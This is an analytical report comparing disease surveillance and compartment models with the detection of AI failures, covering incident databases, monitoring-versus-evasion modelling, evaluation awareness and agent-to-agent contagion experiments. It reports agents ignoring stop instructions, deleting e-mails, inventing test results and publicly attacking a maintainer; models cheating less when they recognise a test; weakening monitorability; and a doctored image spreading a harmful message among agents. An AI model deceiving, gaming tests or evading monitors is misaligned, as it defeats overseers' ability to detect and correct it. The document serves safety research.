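Software engineers have their own equations for defects that nobody has found yet. In 1979, Amrit Goel and Kazu Okumoto published a software reliability growth model, which predicts how many faults testers will have found by a given time. It starts from a fixed stock of faults, a, and assumes that testers find new ones at a rate proportional to the number that remain. In the 1980s, Shigeru Yamada and colleagues replaced the time elapsed with the cumulative testing effort W, measured for example in hours of work. The expected number of faults found is then

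m = a (1 − e^(−bW))

where b is the rate at which an hour of testing finds any particular fault. With 100 faults and b = 0.01, the first hundred hours find about 63, the next hundred 23 and the hundred after that 9. About five faults are still hidden at the end.

The unit here is the fault, not the session, but the mathematics is close to that of undetected infections. If nobody enters the undetected group U and nobody recovers, only detection is left:

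dU/dt = −δU

This is the Goel–Okumoto model, where U is the number of hidden faults and the detection rate δ is b times the daily testing effort. A developer can therefore keep the hidden compartment, and a detection rate that depends on effort, without assuming that anything spreads.

The same model can produce a curve that looks like an epidemic. Suppose a company worried about a product with 100 faults tests it for 5 hours in the first week, then for 10, 20, 40, 80 and 80 hours in the next five weeks. With b = 0.01, testers find about 5, 9, 16, 23, 26 and 12 new faults in those weeks. Discoveries nearly double at first, then peak and fall, although the product never gained any faults. The rise comes from extra testing, as it did in the Michelangelo scare, and the fall comes from having fewer faults left to find.

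Two of the assumptions fit AI models poorly. First, the set of faults may not stay fixed, because developers usually correct a fault with further training or new instructions, and either can introduce others. Second, the simple formula gives every fault the same b, but a fault that appears only in a rare combination of circumstances has a much lower b than one that appears in ordinary conversation. Testers therefore find the easy faults first, and the curve levels off while the hard ones remain. A developer who took the levelling-off to mean that testers had found all the faults would be too optimistic.

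### The sycophantic GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the new version flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI acknowledged that this could raise safety concerns, including for people's mental health.

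The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so the update could reach very many people within two days. By Sunday, when the update had been in general use for two to three days, user feedback and internal monitoring had convinced OpenAI that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

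OpenAI's automated tests of the update generally looked good, but none of its pre-release tests specifically measured sycophancy. The small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because the other results were positive. The company later called this the wrong decision.

The user trial failed, and a larger one would only have measured more precisely how much people liked the flattery. The trial relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI had just added the same kind of rating to the model's training, where it can favour agreeable answers. In reliability terms, the ratings were a coupling factor between the training and the test.

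The case fits the common-source account well. People encountered the behaviour because they received the same new weights, and restoring the old ones removed it. OpenAI thought the root cause may have been a combination of several changes, though, each of which had looked beneficial alone.

### Anthropic's three infrastructure bugs

A few months later, users of Anthropic's Claude models began to complain about poor answers. The cause turned out to be three separate bugs in the systems that run the models, which Anthropic explained in *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (McAllister, 2025):

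- From 5 August, a routing error sent some requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs.
- From 25 August, a faulty configuration occasionally made models produce Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, or obvious errors in code. It affected Opus 4 and 4.1 for three days and Sonnet 4 for about a week.
- Also in late August, a change to Anthropic's code triggered an old bug in a compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chips. As a result, models sometimes dropped the most probable next word. This definitely affected Haiku 3.5 and probably some requests to two other models.

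The routing error affected the most people. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reported that it affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first, and 16% in the worst hour of 31 August. About 30% of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Customers who used Claude through Google's cloud service were almost entirely unaffected.

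The twentyfold rise in 26 days came from a routine change on 29 August to the way Anthropic distributed requests among its servers, which happened to send far more of them to the wrong place. An infection that doubles every six days would produce the same rise, so anyone who saw only the two percentages might have suspected contagion. The routing was also "sticky", so a conversation that reached the wrong server tended to go back there, which kept the same users affected without passing the fault to anybody else.

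Anthropic took about four weeks to identify the routing error. Its evaluations missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. Each bug also had different symptoms on different hardware, so the complaints seemed to have no single cause. When complaints surged on 29 August, Anthropic did not immediately connect them with that day's change. Detailed reports from users helped it find the first two bugs, according to its public log of the incident, *Model output quality* (2025).

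Anthropic's remedies included more sensitive evaluations, run continuously on the systems that serve customers. Mike Hearn, a commenter quoted by InfoQ, thought this missed a more basic problem, which was that the code seemed to lack unit tests (automatic checks of small pieces of a program). A unit test might have caught the compiler bug directly, whereas an evaluation of whole answers could detect it only through its effect on their quality.

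The bugs complicate the idea that every copy has the same defect from the first day. The weights were fine, but two sessions of Sonnet 4 could behave differently because they ran on different servers, so a test on an unaffected server would not reveal faults on the others. The shared cause affected only some sessions, and which ones changed with the routing. The bugs reduced quality but did not clearly make the model's behaviour unsafe, so they are better evidence about how defects escape notice than about how dangerous AI systems fail.

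Something similar happened in spring 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced a month of complaints to three product changes, which had affected different groups of users at different times. One was an instruction to keep answers short, which Anthropic released on 16 April after several weeks of internal testing had found no problem. After users complained, Anthropic ran a broader set of evaluations. One showed a 3% drop in performance, and Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April.

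## The case for borrowing disease surveillance without the transmission model

Health agencies often have to act on case counts they know are wrong. Many cases go untested, laboratories report late, and alarming news can push reports up, as it did in the Michelangelo computer virus scare. Epidemiologists can correct for these problems, and many of their methods work as well for food poisoning as for flu because they don't depend on how people became ill. Some researchers want to apply these methods to AI failures without the transmission equations. *Healthcare AI as Critical Digital Health Infrastructure* (2026), which proposes disease-style surveillance for medical AI, explicitly denies that AI failures are epidemics.

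### What a raw count contains

The number of recorded incidents depends on three things at once:

recorded incidents = uses × harm per use × share of harms recorded

Suppose people have 10 million conversations with a chatbot in a year, one in 100,000 causes harm, and 5% of harms reach a database. That makes 100 harms and 5 recorded incidents. The next year the number of conversations doubles, each is half as likely to cause harm, and press interest raises the recorded share to 15%. There are again 100 harms, but 15 recorded incidents, so the count triples even though the risk of harm per conversation has halved.

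Two of the best-known public databases of AI incidents rely mostly on news reports. Volunteers submit articles to the AI Incident Database, and its editors group articles about the same event. The OECD's monitor collects news automatically and uses language models to pick out incidents and hazards (events that could plausibly lead to an incident). In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) found 1,460 incidents in the AI Incident Database, and 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards in the OECD's monitor.

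Part of that gap comes from how the databases work. The OECD monitor may treat articles about one event as separate events if they appear more than four days apart. It also picks up stories that describe no single event, such as OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026), a news story about another organisation's monthly total. The AI Incident Database has fewer duplicates but depends on a small group of readers, since 123 named people had sent in 84% of its submissions.

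Both miss most harms. As Mengesha and colleagues explain, somebody must notice the harm, recognise that an AI system caused it, make a record and report it. The database must pick up the report and judge it relevant. If half of the remaining harms passed each of these six stages, only 1.6% would reach the database. Sudden, dramatic harms to English-speaking consumers are much more likely to reach it than slow or scattered ones.

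### From incident counts to six phases

Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, tried to correct such counts in steps. (Their team shares three members with that of Mengesha and colleagues.) They first adjusted for reporting delay, which epidemiologists call nowcasting. Counts for recent months are always too low because some incidents are not yet public. If past experience suggests that only a fifth of a month's incidents are public so far, four recorded incidents become an estimated twenty.

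The next step is to divide by exposure, the amount of use that could have led to harm. For self-driving cars, Abraham and colleagues used the miles driven autonomously in California. Nobody counts how often people make deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video), so the team used the number of stars (bookmarks) that eight deepfake tools had on the software site GitHub, halving each star's weight every two years. This measures interest in the tools more than use of them.

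To adjust for media attention to deepfakes, they then predicted each month's incidents from tool availability, Google searches for "deepfake" and a smooth trend over time, and treated any excess over the prediction as a sign of higher risk. Months with more searches had more incidents, but the link was not statistically significant. They did not adjust for media attention to cars, reasoning that bursts of coverage after a crash were too short to matter.

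Finally, they assigned each month to one of six phases, based on how far its level was from the average and whether it was rising:

| Phase | Meaning | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| No evidenced occurrence | Nobody has recorded an incident | Count of zero |
| Rare occurrence | Incidents are sporadic | Low and rising |
| Rapid expansion, unmitigated | Incidents grow faster than use | Rising |
| Endemic, unmitigated | Incidents persist at a high rate | High, not rising |
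| Endemic, mitigated | Incidents persist, but safeguards limit them | Medium, not rising |
| Rare, mitigated | Safeguards keep incidents infrequent | Low, not rising |

The phases are meant to guide policy. A regulator might only monitor a harm in the rare phase but require audits or reports once it expands.

### A test on self-driving cars

California makes it possible to check the results, because companies testing self-driving cars there must report every collision within ten days and their total mileage every year. Abraham and colleagues took 75 incidents from the AI Incident Database, dating from July 2014 to February 2025. The mean reporting delay was 170 days, though the delay curve they fitted has a median of only about 17, so a minority of very late reports pulls up the mean. They then compared the phases inferred from this database with those inferred from the state's collision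 reports from January 2019 onwards. (They describe the overlap as 85 months, but the dates they give span only 74.)

The two sources gave the same phase in 15.3% of months, when chance alone would have produced 9.7%. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect, is therefore

κ = (0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) = 0.062

Late reporting doesn't explain the mismatch. When Abraham and colleagues shifted one series by two months, the correlation between the monthly counts rose only from 0.12 to 0.20.

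However, the two sources could have agreed on the phase in at most 46% of months. The database had no incidents in the other 54%, which put those months in a phase that the state's data never entered, because California had at least one collision every month. The sources also count different things, since the state records even minor collisions, while the database records whatever journalists anywhere found newsworthy. The low kappa shows that news reports are a poor substitute for mandatory ones, but it tests the corrections themselves less directly.

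News-based counts can mislead badly. In October 2023, a robotaxi run by Cruise dragged a pedestrian, and the company suspended its operations. Its collisions fell from between six and eight a month to almost none, but average incident levels in the AI Incident Database were slightly higher in the six months after the suspension than in the six months before. Abraham and colleagues attribute this to a burst of media coverage.

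Mileage data covered only December 2020 to November 2024. In that period, the database had 39 incidents and the cars drove 23.4 million miles, or about 1.7 incidents per million miles. The monthly count was flat while the rate per mile appeared to fall, but the fall was not statistically significant. The mileage data also covered only California, although the incidents came from several places.

Abraham and colleagues then read the incident reports themselves, using what they knew about the industry. They left out Tesla's cars, which a human driver was supervising, and looked for changes in where companies operated. They identified three turning points: Waymo's first incident in California in 2016, Cruise's expansion there in 2022 and its withdrawal in 2023. The period of greatest risk in the state's data falls between the last two. The result is encouraging, but the test was weak because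 they already had the state's data and did not ask an independent panel to repeat the exercise.

### A test on deepfakes

There is nothing to check the deepfake result against. Abraham and colleagues analysed 296 incidents from March 2017 to September 2025 and found one lasting shift, in March 2022, after which the adjusted risk stayed 0.43 standard deviations above its average for 43 months. Raw counts surged only in 2023, so the adjusted figures seemed to show the change about a year earlier. Abraham and colleagues link the shift to the release of the face-swapping tools Roop and FaceFusion, but this is doubtful because both appear to date from 2023.

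The shift held under many changes to the settings. In a more sensitive version of the analysis, however, the main jump came in January 2023, and adjusted risk was back near its average from February 2025, even though incidents had reached a record 13 a month. Abraham and colleagues leave open whether the risk per tool had really fallen or GitHub stars had simply grown faster than incidents. The data can't settle this without a better measure of use.

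They also overruled their own six-phase scheme, which classed the period after the shift as endemic and mitigated. They called it unmitigated because they knew of no measure that had reduced the risk at a structural level. They conclude from both tests that experts should use the statistics to organise their judgement, not to replace it. They add that even a correct diagnosis is of little use if nobody can act on it. Nobody can recall software that thousands of people have copied, whereas a regulator can halt a fleet of cars.

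### Comparing one year with the next

Mengesha and colleagues propose something simpler: decide exactly what to count, then estimate only how it changed between two periods. Their questions specify who or what is at risk, what exposes them, which event counts as harm and over what time. The analyst estimates total harm and total exposure separately, which gives one of four results:

- **Escalating:** harm per use rises, and exposure does not fall.
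- **Mitigating:** exposure rises, but harm per use does not.
- **Concentrating:** exposure falls, but harm per use does not.
- **Receding:** harm per use falls, and exposure does not rise.

If the evidence is too weak to tell, the question counts as unclassifiable.

Comparing periods can measure growth accurately even when most harms go unrecorded. A database that records 1% of harms in both years gives a total that is far too low but the correct growth rate, because the 1% cancels out. The growth rate will be wrong if the recorded share changes, as it may now do at OpenAI. *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* (Kobie, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the company disclosed six more incidents and announced plans for a disclosure framework.

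Their main example is conversations in which people in the United States sought support from a chatbot about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They estimated that there were about 4 million such conversations in 2024, and that the chatbot encouraged the thoughts or failed to discourage them in about 2.4 million. For 2025, they estimated about 12 million conversations, of which about 4 million were harmful in this way. The number of harmful conversations rose by about two thirds, while their share fell from 60% to 33%. The falling share makes the trend "mitigating", a label that could easily mislead anyone who didn't also see the totals.

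The estimates depend heavily on figures OpenAI published in October 2025, including its finding that 0.15% of weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Mengesha and colleagues applied this percentage to every chatbot in both years. Allowing for rough margins of error, their model gave a 59% probability to "mitigating", 32% to "unclassifiable" and 10% to "escalating". The AI Incident Database contained only two matching incidents for 2024, both suicides, so news reports alone could not have supported such an estimate.

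### Collecting incidents from public posts

News reports are also a poor source of cases in which AI agents quietly disobey instructions, because many such cases are technical and cause little lasting harm. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) looked for these cases on the social network X, where users post screenshots of what their AI systems have done. They define scheming as the covert pursuit of goals that conflict with those of users or developers, but they also counted related behaviour, such as openly ignoring an instruction.

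Shaffer Shane and colleagues collected 3,391,950 posts from October 2025 to March 2026 that mentioned AI together with signs of scheming or alarm and included an image or a link to a conversation. A cheap language model discarded all but 183,420. Claude Opus 4.6 then scored those from 0 to 9 for the strength of the evidence, and 895 scored at least 5. Merging posts about the same event left 698 incidents. In a check on 52 posts, Claude's scores agreed with the consensus of two human experts slightly better than the experts agreed with each other.

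Nearly three quarters of the incidents scored 5, the minimum. None scored 9, and only one scored 8. In that incident, a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used software library, rejected an agent's code, and the agent then published a blog post attacking the maintainer. Other agents deleted e-mails after being told to stop, or invented test results.

Incidents rose from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last, a factor of 4.9. Posts that passed the first filter rose by a factor of only 1.7, so growing discussion of the subject probably doesn't explain the whole increase. Growing use might explain the rest, since running three times as many agents by the end would account for nearly all of it even if each agent behaved as before. Nobody outside the AI companies knows how many agents were running, and Shaffer Shane and colleagues accept that their data cannot reliably show whether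 models became more prone to scheme.

The sample has other problems. People on X are more likely than most to work in technology, and many professionals can't publish what happens at work. Some screenshots may be fake despite the filters. It is also hard to tell from a transcript whether an agent that deleted the wrong files was pursuing a goal of its own or had misunderstood the request.

The project continues as the Loss of Control Observatory, with funding from the UK's AI Security Institute. It logged more than 300 cases in July 2026, almost double June's total, according to The News International's *AI 'loss of control' cases nearly double in a month* (2026). That is about the same as the 319 in the month to 12 March. Unless the method changed, reports must have fallen between March and June, so one month's growth is weak evidence of the long-term trend. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton,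 2026) reports that the AI Incident Database added only 148 incidents of all kinds from May to July.

AI companies have far more cases to examine. According to a September 2026 Axios report quoted by Parekh (2026) in *AI*, leading companies were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. Their internal records could supply the missing cases and the missing measure of use.

### Failures that nobody recognises

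Better records would still contain only what somebody had recognised as a failure. The corrections for delay and exposure scale the recorded count, so a count of zero stays zero. Epidemiologists can sometimes estimate how many cases of a known disease went unreported, but they first need a definition of a case. Abraham and colleagues named their first phase "no evidenced occurrence" to make clear that an empty record doesn't prove safety. Mengesha and colleagues say that their method will not identify new ways AI causes harm.

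Shaffer Shane and colleagues ran into this limit. They found no clear case of a model giving a false account of its reasoning, and suggest such cases may be too subtle for users to notice. They also found no sandbagging, in which a model deliberately hides what it can do. That behaviour is mainly a concern in tests, so users would have little chance to see it.

Active searching can find unreported cases, although a searcher still has to realise that something is wrong. Transluce's *Incident Investigations* publishes examples of agent activity found on the public internet, such as agents trying to get past websites' bot checks.

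A medical example shows how a failure can go unreported. *Healthcare AI as Critical Digital Health Infrastructure* describes a model that detected pneumonia in chest X-rays from two hospital systems. Given one patient with pneumonia and one without, it ranked the sick patient higher 93% of the time. At a third hospital system, the figure was 82%. The model had partly learned to recognise which hospital an X-ray came from, and pneumonia was far more common at one of the first two. Ranking patients by hospital alone would have scored 86%. Doctors at those two hospitals would have had nothing to report, because the model appeared to work well there. Researchers discovered the problem only by testing the model elsewhere.

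## The case that hidden failures change in response to detection

The equation for undetected cases uses a single detection rate, δ, which implies that a failure that has survived ten rounds of testing is no harder to find than a new one. According to the fourth position, this assumption is wrong for AI. Developers correct the failures they find, so most of those that remain are ones their tests miss. A capable model may also act differently when it recognises a test. In either case, a developer could find fewer failures each month even though almost as many remain.

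### What testing leaves behind

Suppose a new model has 100 faults, 50 easy to find and 50 hard. Each round of testing has a 20% chance of finding each easy fault and a 1% chance of finding each hard one, and the developer fixes every fault found. After ten rounds, about 5 easy faults and 45 hard ones remain. The average chance of finding a remaining fault has dropped from 10.5% to 3% per round, although no single fault has become harder to find.

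The eleventh round would turn up one or two faults. A developer who still assumed a detection rate of 10.5% would infer that about 15 were left, when the true number is about 51.

Testing still helped here, since it halved the number of faults. Filtering alone can't make hidden faults more numerous unless something also creates or copies them, and AI development can do both. New models often start from the data, methods or weights of older ones, so faults that the tests miss can carry over, while those they catch do not. The effect is stronger when developers train a model on the same measure they test it with, as OpenAI partly did with user ratings for the sycophantic version of GPT-4o.

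### The chlamydia variant that Swedish tests missed

Infections can change under testing too. In 2006, the Swedish county of Halland recorded an unexpected 25% fall in chlamydia. *Towards Multitarget Testing in Molecular Microbiology* describes how two researchers, Ripa and Nilsson, tested samples with both their usual test and one that targeted a different piece of the bacterium's DNA. In 13% of the samples, only the second test was positive. Those samples contained a new variant missing 377 base pairs of DNA, including the only target of two widely used tests, made by Abbott and Roche.

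Some Swedish counties used a third test, from Becton Dickinson, which had a different target and detected the variant. This allowed Herrmann, Törner and colleagues (2008), in *Emergence and Spread of Chlamydia trachomatis Variant, Sweden*, to compare the two groups of counties:

| Test in use | Positive tests, early 2004 | Early 2005 | Early 2006 | Variant's share of cases, by county |
|---|---|---|---|---|
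| Abbott or Roche | 7.8% | 7.5% | 6.7% | 20–64% |
| Becton Dickinson | 7.9% | 7.8% | 7.8% | 7–19% |

The last column comes from twelve counties whose samples the team re-examined with additional tests in late 2006 and early 2007.

The equations for undetected cases show why the choice of test would matter. Testing and treatment cut short infections with the ordinary strain, but not with the variant. The reproduction numbers are therefore

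R (ordinary) = β / (δ + γ)

R (variant) = β / γ

and the variant's is larger by a factor of 1/(1 − a), where a is the share of ordinary cases that testing detects. If testing detects half of them, the variant's reproduction number is twice as high. Better testing for the ordinary strain gives the variant a bigger advantage, and a test that detects both gives it none.

The ratio of variant to ordinary cases grows by a factor of e^δ per year. If δ were 1 per year, a variant that began as one case in a thousand would make up a fifth of all cases after about five and a half years. The Swedish variant had roughly that long to spread. *Chlamydia trachomatis samples testing falsely negative in the Aptima Combo 2 test* cites an estimate that it emerged between 2000 and 2002.

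Herrmann and colleagues quote an estimate that about 8,000 cases went undetected in 2006. Sweden recorded 32,555 cases that year and 47,099 the next, after laboratories had changed their tests. *Repeat infection with Chlamydia trachomatis* notes that experts interpreted the increase as a catch-up effect. Anyone who relied on the recorded counts would have thought that control was improving in Halland while the variant was spreading, and that control had collapsed nationally when laboratories were starting to find the missing cases.

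Test failure may not fully explain the variant's spread. The variant made up 64% of cases in Dalarna County, and Herrmann and colleagues suspected that it had been there longer than elsewhere. They also left open whether it had some biological advantage. The later Finnish paper on the Aptima test more firmly attributes the variant's advantage to the failed tests. It reports a similar problem in Finland in 2019, where a change in the bacterium's genetic material probably caused another test to miss infections.

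The bacterium's deletion arose by chance, not in response to the tests. Of 48 samples from different places, 46 had identical sequences in the regions that Herrmann and colleagues compared, which suggests that a single strain had spread recently. A hidden AI failure could become more common in the same way, without deliberate concealment, if it passes from one model to the next and developers remove its more visible competitors.

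In 2008, Abbott and Roche introduced tests with two targets each, so a strain would have to lose both targets to escape detection. An AI developer could likewise combine tests that rely on different evidence. But Kim and colleagues found that AI models often make the same mistakes, so two AI graders may offer little more protection than one.

Detection can also weaken without a new variant. Smid, Althaus and Low (2019), in *Discrepancies between observed data and predictions from mathematical modelling*, examined why chlamydia screening had reduced infections less than models predicted. Of their four compartmental models, the one that best fitted data from England included partial immunity and a falling proportion of tests done in infected people. When that proportion falls, a health agency could run the same number of tests every year and find fewer cases, even if just as many people were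 infected.

### EleutherAI's model of monitoring and evasion

In 2026, the AI research group EleutherAI published a model in which detection weakens as misbehaviour grows. It describes the work AI systems do to build future AI systems. Cooperative work helps keep those future systems open to human oversight, while uncooperative work makes them harder to oversee or correct. Each kind of work tends to produce systems that do more of the same. The unit of work is a completed task, so an AI system that acts uncooperatively in 5% of its tasks counts as 5% uncooperative.

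New uncooperative work comes from two sources:

new uncooperative work = (1 − f) × (leakage + k × q)

Leakage is what people and cooperative AI produce by accident, and EleutherAI's central estimate is that it makes up about 6% of their output. The second term, self-propagation, depends on q, the uncooperative share of AI labour, and k, how well uncooperative work reproduces itself compared with cooperative work. Leakage resembles Wu and colleagues' seeds, which arise without contact, and self-propagation resembles transmission. The fraction f covers misbehaviour that developers have both observed and fixed.

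Developers can fix only what they have observed, and the observed share depends on a contest:

observed share = m / (m + e)

Here m is monitoring, the stock of audits, filters and other tools that cover known kinds of misbehaviour. People and cooperative AI add to it. The stock of evasion, e, grows when uncooperative AI develops ways to avoid detection. It also grows as AI systems become larger and more complex, because this creates new places for failures to go unnoticed even if nothing is hiding them. If m and e are equal, monitoring covers half of all misbehaviour.

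This creates a feedback loop that the SIR model lacks. As uncooperative work increases, so does evasion, and developers observe and fix a smaller share of misbehaviour. That leaves more uncooperative work to reproduce itself.

In the central run, 5% of AI labour is uncooperative at the start and monitoring covers half of it, so developers observe a rate of 2.5%. At that point, people do five times as much AI development as AI does. As AI takes over the work, the uncooperative share rises and eventually settles at about 25%. EleutherAI somewhat arbitrarily treats 10% as the threshold for high risk. The share passes that threshold about 1.4 years after AI labour overtakes human labour, assuming AI labour keeps doubling every five months.

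In the equations, the observed share falls from 50% to about 34% by the time the uncooperative share levels off at 25%. If the observed share stayed at 50%, the uncooperative share would level off at about 16%. A model with a constant detection rate would therefore underestimate the rise by nearly half.

The product k(1 − f) roughly corresponds to a reproduction number. It rises from 0.72 to about 0.81 as detection weakens. Because it stays below 1, uncooperative work would die out if leakage stopped. But each accidental unit leads to a total of about three and a half units at the lower value and more than five at the higher one.

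EleutherAI then changed one input at a time. Tripling monitoring relative to total investment in AI development keeps the uncooperative share below 10%. Fixing known problems about six times as fast does too, but with sharply diminishing returns. Even extremely fast repairs cannot bring the share below about 8%, because they don't address misbehaviour that nobody has observed. Starting with a smaller uncooperative share does not change the final share in the model.

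### Good and bad paths that look alike

EleutherAI also ran the model many times with different values for seven uncertain inputs. In 35% of runs, the uncooperative share ended below 10%. The chance of this good outcome rose to 60% if observed misbehaviour was no higher than today's when AI labour matched human labour, and fell to 29% if it was higher. Even with a low observed rate, then, a good outcome was far from guaranteed. For every good path, there was a bad one whose observed rate stayed within two percentage points of the good path's rate indefinitely.

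Developers see only the product of two unknown quantities, the ​share of work that is uncooperative and the fraction of it that monitoring covers. An observed rate of 2.5% could mean that 5% of work is uncooperative and monitoring covers half of it, or that 25% is uncooperative and monitoring covers a tenth. High readings are less ambiguous, since an observed rate of 20% means the true rate is at least 20%. A sudden rise in misbehaviour also tends to show up, because uncooperative AI needs time to build up ways to evade monitoring, but gradual change is harder to notice.

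Several of the most important inputs are little better than guesses:

- **Present detection.** EleutherAI sets the observed share at 50%, within a range of 30% to 90%. This rests on artificial monitoring tests and on how often organisations detect their own security breaches.
- **Evasion against monitoring.** It assumes that a unit of uncooperative labour adds twice as much evasion as a unit of cooperative labour adds monitoring. It admits that it has no strong reason for choosing 2 and cannot rule out 10.
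- **Self-propagation.** It sets k to 1, so that neither kind of work has an advantage, mainly for want of evidence either way.
- **Leakage from AI.** It assumes that cooperative AI leaks as much as people do. Halving the estimate would keep the uncooperative share below 10%.

The starting rate of 2.5% is also uncertain. It is based partly on simulated audits by Google DeepMind, in which sabotage fell from 2–3% of runs to fractions of a percent when the scenarios became more natural.

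Most AI misbehaviour today does not propagate itself, which is the most important caveat to the comparison with infection. EleutherAI calibrated the model as if all of it did, because it expects self-propagation to become more common. If only a tenth of misbehaviour propagated itself, uncooperative work would end up at about 1.5% of AI labour. The 25% figure is therefore better read as a result of the assumptions than as a forecast.

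Other simplifications make the model too optimistic. Some uncooperative traits would probably propagate better than others and come to dominate, so k would rise over time instead of staying constant. Propagation might also become easier temporarily, for example when a new route opens and developers haven't yet closed it. When EleutherAI allowed leakage and propagation to fluctuate, the share of runs that ended well fell from 35% to between 20% and 29%.

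EleutherAI's *When AI builds AI, will we maintain control?*, a plain-language companion, responds to the objection that deceptive AI would make any such model useless. It argues that deception distorts the observed rate first, and that the underlying rates of leakage and propagation are much harder to disturb. This is a reasonable claim about how the system works, but it does not solve the measurement problem. EleutherAI inferred its leakage rate from observed misbehaviour and a guess about how much goes unobserved, so an error in either affects the forecast. It proposes re-testing old models with newer audits to narrow the gap.

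### Models that recognise tests

EleutherAI's evasion term matters more because, by 2025, some AI models could tell when someone was checking on them. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) cites a finding that Claude Sonnet 3.7 recognised tests of its alignment and often understood their precise purpose. Chow reported in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (June 2026) that Chinese models had gone from almost no such recognition to nearly the level of American ones in a few months.

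Enough models can now recognise when they are being tested that researchers have built tools to measure this ability. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark that measures how reliably models recognise tests and how recognisable each test is. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that all the models it studied represented tests and real use differently inside their networks. It also describes how an outside evaluator declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results would have been unreliable.

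A model that recognises a test lowers the detection rate only if it then behaves better than it would in real use. The evidence on this is mixed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites one study in which reasoning models that said they were being tested behaved much as they otherwise would. Another study it cites found that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities.

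*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, OpenAI, 2026) compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in comparable real work. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured shifted the results substantially, in one direction when the description was correct and in the other when it was incorrect. For these models, test results would overstate the failure rate in real use, whereas the usual worry is that tests understate it.

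The more worrying pattern appeared in a newer model, Claude Fable 5.2, which cheated much less when its instructions mentioned that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that adding this sentence lowered cheating on one task from 34% of runs to 7%. For the model's predecessor, Fable 5.1, the same sentence lowered cheating only from 57% to 53%. The result is tentative because it comes from a few days' work and a single added sentence.

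If a rarer failure followed the same pattern, it would occur about a fifth as often in recognised tests as in real use. For a failure that affects one real session in 1,000, a test of 3,000 sessions would have a 45% chance of producing an example, instead of 95%. A developer who assumed the test was representative would be too confident after finding nothing.

### Monitoring during use

Developers can also look for failures after a model's release. They typically have one AI agent review another's actions and the reasoning it writes as it works, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). Monitorability is the extent to which such checks can reveal what a system is doing. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* (May 2026) draws on 25 interviews with experts to describe ways in which oversight might weaken.

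By December, the institute had found that many of the properties that make systems monitorable were weakening in its tests of frontier models, "some faster than we anticipated" (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*). Newer models could solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning, according to a summary by the Chinese news site ifeng (2026). They were also better at controlling what their written reasoning contained when researchers told them to, and they sometimes behaved differently when monitored. The institute still considered monitoring useful, especially for misbehaviour that requires long reasoning, but saw no sign that the trend would reverse by itself.

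This decline need not involve deception. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that improvements in basic training and some design changes made models better at solving problems without written reasoning. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, could increase their control over what they wrote. The study used these two abilities as imperfect stand-ins for monitorability and concluded that models would become harder to monitor as developers scaled them up.

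Much of this is what EleutherAI calls the passive part of evasion, which grows with AI systems even if none of them tries to hide anything. If developers removed every uncooperative tendency from their models, the active part would stop growing, but monitoring would still have to keep up with the passive part.

The December findings support the claim that detection rates change, but they do not provide a new value for δ. The institute measured how well models control their written reasoning when explicitly instructed to, and had no figures for how often models do this in ordinary use.

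## Do running AI systems pass unsafe behaviour to one another?

Researchers can test for contagion between AI agents by placing an affected agent among unaffected ones and counting how many of the others change. Experiments since 2024 leave little doubt that unsafe behaviour can pass from one running system to another. It is much less clear how often this happens by accident, because nearly all the experiments began with a case that was created deliberately. Many also measured only one part of R, such as the chance that an agent adopts bad behaviour after encountering it.

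### Agents that chat in pairs

The best-known demonstration, now mostly of historical interest, is *Agent Smith* (Gu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), which simulated up to a million agents running LLaVA-1.5, a small model that can read images. The host was an agent together with its memory, which included an album of the last ten images it had received. Each round paired the agents at random, one as questioner and the other as answerer. The questioner chose an image from its album, asked about it and passed a copy to the answerer. The researchers had altered one image so that agents that used it tended to produce a particular harmful message.

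With 256 agents and one starting case, 88–94% had produced the message at least once by round 16, and over 99% by round 24. The number of rounds grows with the logarithm of the population, because the number of cases multiplies by a constant factor while cases are rare. If every exposure succeeds and nobody recovers, that factor is 1.5 per round, since each carrier is a questioner half the time. A population a thousand times larger then needs about 17 more rounds. Gu and colleagues give about 14, because they treat the rounds as continuous time.

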